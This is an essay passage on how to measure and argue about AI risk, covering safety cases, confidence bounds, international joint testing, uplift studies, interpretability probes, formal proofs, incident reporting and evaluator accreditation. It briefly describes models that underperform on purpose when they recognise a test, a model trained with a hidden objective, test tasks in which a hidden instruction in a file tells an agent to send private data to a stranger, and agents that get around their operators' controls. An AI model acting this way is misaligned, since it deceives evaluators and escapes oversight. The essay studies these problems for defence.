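Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an example of the inability argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It concerns help with cyberattacks and runs roughly as follows:

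1. List the ways in which the model could increase the harm from cyberattacks, such as helping a beginner do what now takes an expert.
2. For each way, choose test tasks that are no harder than the real attack, so that a model which fails at the tasks would also fail at the attack.
3. Show that the model fails at them, even with good prompts and tools.
4. Conclude that the model does not add an unacceptable amount of risk.

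Each step can go wrong in a familiar way. The list in step 1 may leave out an attack nobody has imagined. Step 2 depends on construct validity. In step 3, the testers may not have found the best prompts, or the model may have done badly on purpose because it recognised the test. The template helps by giving reviewers a place in the argument to raise each doubt.

An inability argument no longer holds once the model becomes able to do the harmful task. Anthropic reports that Claude models have already broken into the real systems of other organisations, so a developer of such a model can't base its cybersecurity case on inability. It has to argue from safeguards or from the model's tendencies, which are harder to measure. One convincing demonstration can show that a model is able to do something, but a claim about its tendencies has to cover countless situations that testers have not tried.

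Some developers have begun to use these methods. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework calls for a review of a safety case before the company releases a model that reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic's risk reports have a similar structure.

### Putting a number on confidence

Reviewers of the clinic's safety case might want to know how confident they should be in the main claim. Suppose they judge each of the four smaller claims to be 95% likely, and the main claim holds if all four are true. If the claims are independent, the probability is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they may depend on one another, the reviewers can still use this rule:

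probability that all claims are true ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about each claim)

If four claims each have a 5% doubt, confidence that all four are true is at least 80%. It can be at most 95%, which happens if the same hidden fault would make all four false together. A safety case with 100 claims would need much smaller doubts, because at 1% each the guaranteed minimum is 0%.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) showed, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, how much this kind of doubt matters when the permitted failure rate is low. Let *y* be the claimed upper limit on the failure rate and *x* the doubt about that claim. If the claim is true, the next use fails with a probability of at most *y*. If it is false, the worst possibility is that the next use certainly fails. So:

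probability of failure on the next use ≤ (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

Suppose a developer is 99% confident that its model fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The chance of failure on any one use is then at most 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 1.1%, and almost all of that comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false. This bound deliberately makes the harsh assumption that the model is certain to fail if the claim is false, which evidence from real use would often rule out. But a developer that is only 99% confident in its safety argument can't claim a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe unless it also has reason to think the danger would be small if the argument were wrong.

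The inputs are also a problem, because the 95% and the 99% are opinions. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) reviewed proposals for calculating confidence. It found that the techniques could give implausible answers, and that their inventors usually offered an illustrative example instead of an experiment. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried to quantify confidence in a cyber inability argument. The numbers were hard to produce, but the attempt helped to improve the argument. Even if nobody should take the final product seriously, such numbers seem most useful at present for improving arguments, because a reviewer who gives a claim 60% has to explain the missing 40%.

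### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. For years, fuel had been able to reach a duct that carried very hot air. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

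Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had been flying for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork that would confirm this. At the end, about 40% of the hazards they had identified were still open and about 30% were unclassified.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, generalized the criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. This bias is even more of a concern in AI, because the company that writes the safety argument usually wants to release its model before its rivals release theirs.

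Defenders of safety cases accept most of this. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping them but calling them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment do more of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes the search for objections part of the method. Authors and reviewers record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and keep each one in the document with its answer. The last column of the clinic's table is a simple version of this.

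Another reply is that a list invites the same bias, because a firm that fills in Annex IV also wants its product to pass. A list also gives readers less chance to notice weak reasoning. This is fair, but in a long argument, a professional diagram with hundreds of boxes can make thin evidence look thorough. Outside review is not enough by itself, since the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. A reviewer should be free to reject the case and should have time and money to look for contrary evidence. For frontier models, this would mean an outside team whose task is to write the best case against release.

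### Whether a safety case removes the measurement problem

A safety case can reduce how much measurement a decision needs. When the clinic sent messages about young children straight to a nurse, it no longer had to know the sorter's miss rate for that group. Developers of other systems can also reduce the need for measurement by narrowing the permitted use, adding a conventional program that blocks certain actions, or releasing the system in stages. They can use the structure of the argument to find the uncertain claim that would be most useful to eliminate.

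A safety case is also a fairer standard for trained models than DO-178C, because it doesn't require links from each requirement to particular lines of code and so doesn't exclude neural networks from the start. NIST's remark about documentation is therefore too pessimistic if "the standard expected of traditionally engineered software" can mean a sound safety case. The clinic could write one for its sorter with a month of data and a few sensible restrictions, even though the sorter is a language model and far from one of the "simplest of cases".

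Some claims remain that the developer can neither measure nor design away. For a frontier model that acts by itself for many different customers, one such claim is that it will behave in use as it did in tests. The developer can put this claim in a box on the diagram and attach every test result it has, but the claim is about what happens outside those tests. A reviewer can see exactly what evidence is missing, and must then refuse the case, ask for a narrower use, or accept a risk of unknown size.

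## Research that could close the gap

Measurement scientists use the term metrological traceability for an unbroken chain of calibrations from a measurement to an agreed reference. Because of such a chain, a nurse who weighs a baby doesn't have to take the scale maker's word. A technician has checked the scale with a 5-kilogram test weight. A calibration laboratory has compared that weight with a more accurate one, and has compared its own weights with those of a national institute such as NIST. Metrological traceability is unrelated to requirements traceability, which links requirements to code.

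Every link in the chain has a stated uncertainty. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

total uncertainty = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + *u*₃²)

If the uncertainty is 0.1 grams for the laboratory's weight, 0.5 grams for the test weight and 5 grams for the scale, the combined uncertainty is 5.03 grams. Nearly all of it comes from the scale, so buying a better test weight would waste money. Laboratories also check one another by measuring the same object and comparing results.

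AI testers can already do part of this by stating their uncertainty, using old statistical methods or the newer ones that NIST described in AI 800-3. Comparing laboratories should be easier than in physics, because anyone can copy a model's parameter file exactly, while a metal weight wears. It is much harder to supply the reference at the end of the chain.

### What could serve as a reference

Food laboratories can buy peanut butter from NIST with certified amounts of nutrients. A laboratory that measures different amounts has reason to suspect its own method. Several things could serve the same purpose in AI testing.

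| Possible reference | What testers could check with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen open-weight model | Whether laboratories get the same score for the same system | Nobody knows its true score for a property such as safety |
| Questions with certain answers | Whether a grader marks correctly | Few harms have an answer key |
| A model with a fault that someone planted | Whether a tester finds the fault | Natural faults may be harder to find |
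| Expert judgement | Whether an AI grader agrees with experts | Experts may disagree with one another |
| Recorded outcomes, such as crashes | Whether a test score predicts harm | They come late, and some harms have no record |

Expert judgement is the easiest of these to use for calibration. Suppose an AI grader flags 4% of a chatbot's answers as harmful. Experts check a sample and find that the grader catches 80% of harmful answers (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The clinic can then correct the grader's figure:

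true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 2.6%

The corrected estimate is sensitive to the calibration. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, it would fall by half, to 1.3%. Experts would have to label about 3,000 harmless answers to measure the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point. The method also ultimately relies on expert judgment, so it doesn't work where experts can't agree, as with the psychiatrists who rated answers on mental health.

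AI testing could use references set by convention, as physical measurement does. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, so nobody had to prove that the cylinder was right. Testers could likewise agree that a particular test defines "refusal". But the convention worked for mass because an object's mass doesn't change from place to place, while a model's miss rate depends on the clinic where it is used. An agreed reference would make scores comparable without showing that they hold in use.

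*The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), argues that national measurement institutes should have a leading role in building confidence in AI. NPL is one of these institutes, so it has an interest in the answer. In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, Duncan writes of "traceable confidence" in information supply chains. But confidence has no agreed unit, and someone would first have to decide what it should be traced back to.

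### When several institutes test the same model

In autumn 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean AI safety institutes compared their test results by running the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that their first results on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, differed by more than 5 percentage points, even though all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

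The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They had extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the reasoning. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the correction.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), F1 | 77.5% | 73.3% ± 0.4 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

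Calibration laboratories have a standard way to judge whether two results agree:

*E* = (result 1 − result 2) ÷ √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *U* is the margin of error at 95% confidence, and the results agree if *E* is between −1 and 1. The margins in the table match the standard errors expected from GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so each *U* is about twice the margin in the table. For the US and UK results, *E* is about 1.0 on GSM8K, which is borderline, and 9.6 on SQuAD 2.0, which is far outside the limit.

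The institutes deliberately chose different prompts to see how much the choice mattered, and the US team spent extra time improving its prompt, so the SQuAD gap doesn't mean anyone made a mistake. But a buyer who saw only "82.7% ± 0.3" would not know that another competent laboratory could report 73.3%. The stated margin accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of method, which had a much larger effect.

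The agreement on GSM8K is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the institutes reached it after seeing one another's results. A laboratory may stop looking for mistakes once its figure matches. Comparisons of physical standards prevent this by collecting all results before anyone sees the others', and the institutes discussed a similar remedy, registering the method in advance. Agreement is also not evidence of construct validity, and the network acknowledged that GSM8K was probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

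Later exercises were more ambitious but compared laboratories less directly. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

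Two models worked as agents and two others judged them, alongside human annotators. The scoring did not make incompetent agents look safe, as AgentHarm's can, because partly completing a harmful task counted as a failure. So did refusing an innocent one. The main measure of the AI judges was simple:

discrepancy rate = tasks where the human and the AI judge disagree ÷ tasks that the human could assess

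This figure may be too low, because the annotators could see the AI judges' verdicts and may have been influenced by them. It is also not corrected for chance. Singapore ran the main tests in this part of the exercise for everyone, so the results can't show whether nine laboratories would have got the same numbers. If agents seemed less safe in Telugu than in French, the reason might be that the Telugu annotators were stricter.

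In the third joint testing exercise, three members ran the cybersecurity tests themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States took no part in that exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who did what in all three exercises, found no later one. The British and American institutes have since produced a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST lists the assessment among its news on testing. A joint report allows a comparison between institutes only if each also gives its own results.

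This kind of work would change premise 3, that methods for measuring risk and trustworthiness are not yet robust or verifiable. So far, it has changed that premise only for repeatability, on narrow tests whose code the laboratories share.

### Guidance, blind data and tailor-made tests

NIST has tried to spread good practice through AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing and running automated benchmarks and to analysing and reporting the results. When the guide came out in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* stated that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST had written something similar about measurement three years earlier. The guide was still a draft in July, when other guidance cited it.

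That other guidance came from the same international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 they published a list of practices they agree on, along with open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary. NIST's 2023 remark about a "lack of consensus", taken literally, is therefore a little out of date, but only for automated tests.

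The network's July guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. They should define what they want to measure before they start, and check automated graders against people on a representative sample. Grading should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The network also warns that automation can push testers towards whatever a machine can score easily. It leaves a good deal out, as the clinic would notice:

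| Outside the guidance | What the clinic would want to know |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system) | Can a patient trick the sorter into moving a message up? |
| Tests of agents | If the model could also book appointments, would it book the right ones? |
| Expert assessment | Does it judge symptoms as well as a specialist? |
| Behavioural tendencies | Does it favour patients who sound angry? |
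| Studies of what people can do with a model's help | Do nurses find emergencies sooner with it than without it? |
| Open-world tests | How does it cope outside a controlled test? |
| Interpretation of results | Is a 2% miss rate good enough? |

The network points to other guides for several of these, which partly explains the omissions. But the omissions include most of the questions on which the evidence is weakest. An evaluator could follow every page and soundly measure what a model can do without learning what it tends to do.

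NIST (2026) launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July to address contamination. Dataset owners give NIST their data and a task, developers submit their models, and NIST tests the models without showing developers the data. NIST plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty and eventually to have hundreds of tasks.

The AITE programme started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks. AITE could weaken premise 3 where leaked questions are the problem. A clinic that contributed its own messages would learn how several models rank them, but the result would apply well to that clinic and perhaps to no other.

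NIST's other new framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), goes further in the same direction. The August draft sets out four stages in which an organisation designs its own assessment. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The system goes through a series of "Events", which produce data on the concepts the organisation cares about. The clinic might choose a month of live messages, a day with half the nurses away and an attack by a patient who wants to jump the queue. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests.

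A test that fits one clinic closely has better external validity, but its results can't be compared with another clinic's unless both tests include some of the same Events. Physical measurement rarely requires this choice between local fit and comparability, so the baby scale is an imperfect model here. It is probably sensible to use both a small shared test to compare products and a local test to decide whether to use them.

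Britain is paying for more basic research. NPL set the launch of its new Centre for AI Measurement for 10 November 2026 and lists quantifying uncertainty among the centre's aims. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official contract notice on Find a Tender, puts the contract's value at £10.5 million before tax, and the work requested includes performance measures with a focus on highly capable systems. A related notice on the same site gives the term as April 2026 to March 2030, so the budget is about £2.6 million a year. It is too early for results, and the sum is modest for a problem this broad.

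### Measuring how far a model helps people do harm

A developer can count how often a model answers dangerous questions, but the risk depends on what people can do with the answers. An uplift study measures this by having one group attempt a task with the model and a control group attempt it with, for example, only an internet search. The difference in their success rates is the uplift.

In November 2026, NIST published a draft on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's term for the kinds of system that other people call AI. NIST began using it in place of "AI" in autumn 2026, when its centre for AI standards and testing, CAISI, became CAISSI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives the full name as the Center for Advancing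 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methodological difficulties of uplift studies. One difficulty is sample size. If 10 of 100 people succeed with a model and 5 of 100 succeed without it, the model seems to double their chances, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points. A study needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 10%, and each person may have to spend days in a laboratory.

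The models tested in such a study may be obsolete by the time it is complete. A 2025 laboratory trial is known for finding that language models gave novices no clear benefit. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some readers had instead attributed the result to the novices' lack of practical skill that no text could supply. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial is poor evidence about current models, though it remains good evidence about those from mid-2025.

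Benchmarks are quicker to repeat than uplift studies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the data company Scale made to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. Uplift studies would be useful for calibrating benchmarks like this one. If several trials showed that uplift rises with the benchmark score, testers could use a new model's score to estimate its uplift in a day. The uncertainty of that estimate would include the scatter in those trials.

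That would add evidence about premise 3 where the least exists. It would give developers a measurement of one factor in the risk of misuse, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but they would still have to guess how many people will try.

### Reading a model's internal workings

These programmes all improve the measurement of behaviour. Interpretability research instead tries to find out what happens inside a model, so it would change premise 2, that evidence about a trained model must come mainly from measuring its behaviour.

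The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers record the values *h* of a model's neurons on two sets of inputs, such as obvious tests and ordinary requests. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* that separate the two sets:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

If the score for a new input is high, the model's internal state resembles its state during tests, even if its written reasoning never mentions a test. Researchers can also subtract this pattern from the model's neuron activations while it runs. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. This could help separate the two failure rates that a behavioural test mixes, although removing the pattern may also disturb the model's other behaviour.

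A complete explanation would do much more, because an engineer could trace a behaviour to the mechanism that produces it. This would restore something like the upward links that trained models lack. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic's team had found a full account of a model's mechanisms difficult to reach and would concentrate on safety work with results within 18 months. Tools that turn internal activity into readable text have been more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

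Users of a partial tool have to find out how often it is wrong, and testing it on planted faults can help. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data, did not. The experiment resembles the certified jar on a small scale, because the organisers knew the right answer. It doesn't show how well the same methods would find a fault that nobody planted, which may take a form the testers have not thought of.

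Even an unreliable instrument is useful if it detects faults that behavioural tests miss. Interpretability has so far supplemented behavioural evidence, and premise 2 still holds for large models.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proof can replace behavioural evidence where people can state exactly what they want. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. Nobody has to trust the author, who may be an AI model that makes frequent mistakes.

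This method used to take so much work that it was limited to a few critical programs. Researchers took about 20 person-years to develop the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of under 10,000 lines that was finished in 2009. AI models can now write such proofs with much less human work, because they can try thousands of steps and the checker rejects the bad ones using very little compute. That makes proof realistic for ordinary software, including the programs around a trained model.

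The clinic has a rule that messages about children under five go to a nurse. Its specification might read:

for every message *m*: if age(*m*) < 5, then queue(*m*) = nurse

An AI model could write the program and a proof that it obeys the rule for every possible message, which no amount of testing could establish. But suppose the program fills in 1 January 1900 when a record has no date of birth. A newborn with no recorded date of birth is then treated as well over a hundred years old, and the message goes to the sorter. The proof is still correct, because the specification assumes that age(*m*) is the patient's real age, and no checker can detect that it isn't.

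People then check the specification instead of the program, which is less work when the specification is one line and the program is thousands. But the approach is unreliable when the AI model also writes the specification and nobody reads it carefully, because even a faulty program can satisfy a weak specification.

This route changes premise 2 for parts of a system, such as the payment limit, the access rules for patients' files and the program that decides which actions an agent may take. If proofs become easy to produce, developers may also replace some trained models with conventional programs. Solvers can already prove narrow properties of small neural networks, but AI hasn't supplied the missing definition of an urgent message. Even if AI wrote a 10,000-page definition, the clinic would have to test it on real messages, which again means measuring behaviour.

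### Incident reports need a denominator

Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because airlines record flights and flight hours as well as accidents. AI incident reporting has started with accidents rather than usage. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including notifying the government of incidents and sharing information publicly.

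The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's controls. This excludes cases where an agent obeys a criminal's hidden instruction, because the criminal instructed the action. The definition is reasonable for research on loss of control, but a count of control incidents would leave out much of the misuse if it were used as a total for harmful behaviour by agents.

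The list has no separate practice for publishing how many tasks the agents carried out, and without that number a count is easy to misread. Four incidents in 10 million tasks is a rate of 0.4 per million. If the next quarter brings 12 incidents in 60 million tasks, the count has tripled while the rate has halved. Detection matters too:

reported incidents = tasks × chance of an incident × share noticed × share reported

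A company that improves its monitoring will notice more incidents and may look more dangerous than a careless rival. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking companies to report the number and kinds of tasks, and how many planted incidents their monitors catch. Companies already know the number of tasks, so closing this gap depends more on a reporting rule than on research.

Information sharing is still at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists information sharing as an area for future work. Good exposure counts would change premise 3 for harms that are frequent and visible enough to count, as mileage did for driverless cars.

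### Accredited, independent evaluators

Better methods are of limited use if the company being tested chooses who applies them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by outside firms they select. This is slightly too strong, because government institutes also test models, though they usually depend on the companies' cooperation.

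The proposed federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Assignment may be the most valuable part. If each competent auditor independently has a 30% chance of missing a certain fault, a company that could consult three auditors and publish the most favourable report would have a report that missed the fault 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), rather than 30% with one assigned auditor, even if all three were honest.

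Paying the fees would be optional, however, and developers that expect a bad report have the most reason not to pay. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would create steadier demand, but the selection problem would remain if the law lets companies choose their auditors.

Accreditation has begun with certifiers. BMTA, a British association for measurement and testing, reported in January 2026 that UKAS, the national accreditation service, had granted the standards body BSI the world's first accreditation for certifying AI. UKAS had been preparing since 2024 to accredit certification of AI management systems. These systems, like the European standard EN 18286, concern how a company organises its work, not how often its model fails.

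Testing laboratories in other fields have to prove that they can measure accurately. An organiser sends each laboratory the same sample, whose contents it knows, and a laboratory that reports inaccurate results can lose its accreditation. An AI accreditor could test evaluators in the same way by giving each of them the same frozen model with a planted fault. It would learn which evaluators find the fault, how many false alarms they raise and whether they agree with one another. It could repeat the test each year with a new fault.

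Independent evaluators could repeat a developer's work, which would affect the second half of premise 3, the claim that methods aren't verifiable. They would also close some gaps that come from secrecy. But they can't strengthen a weak method, and if a model recognises when it is being tested, an auditor can only report more candidly how doubtful the result is.
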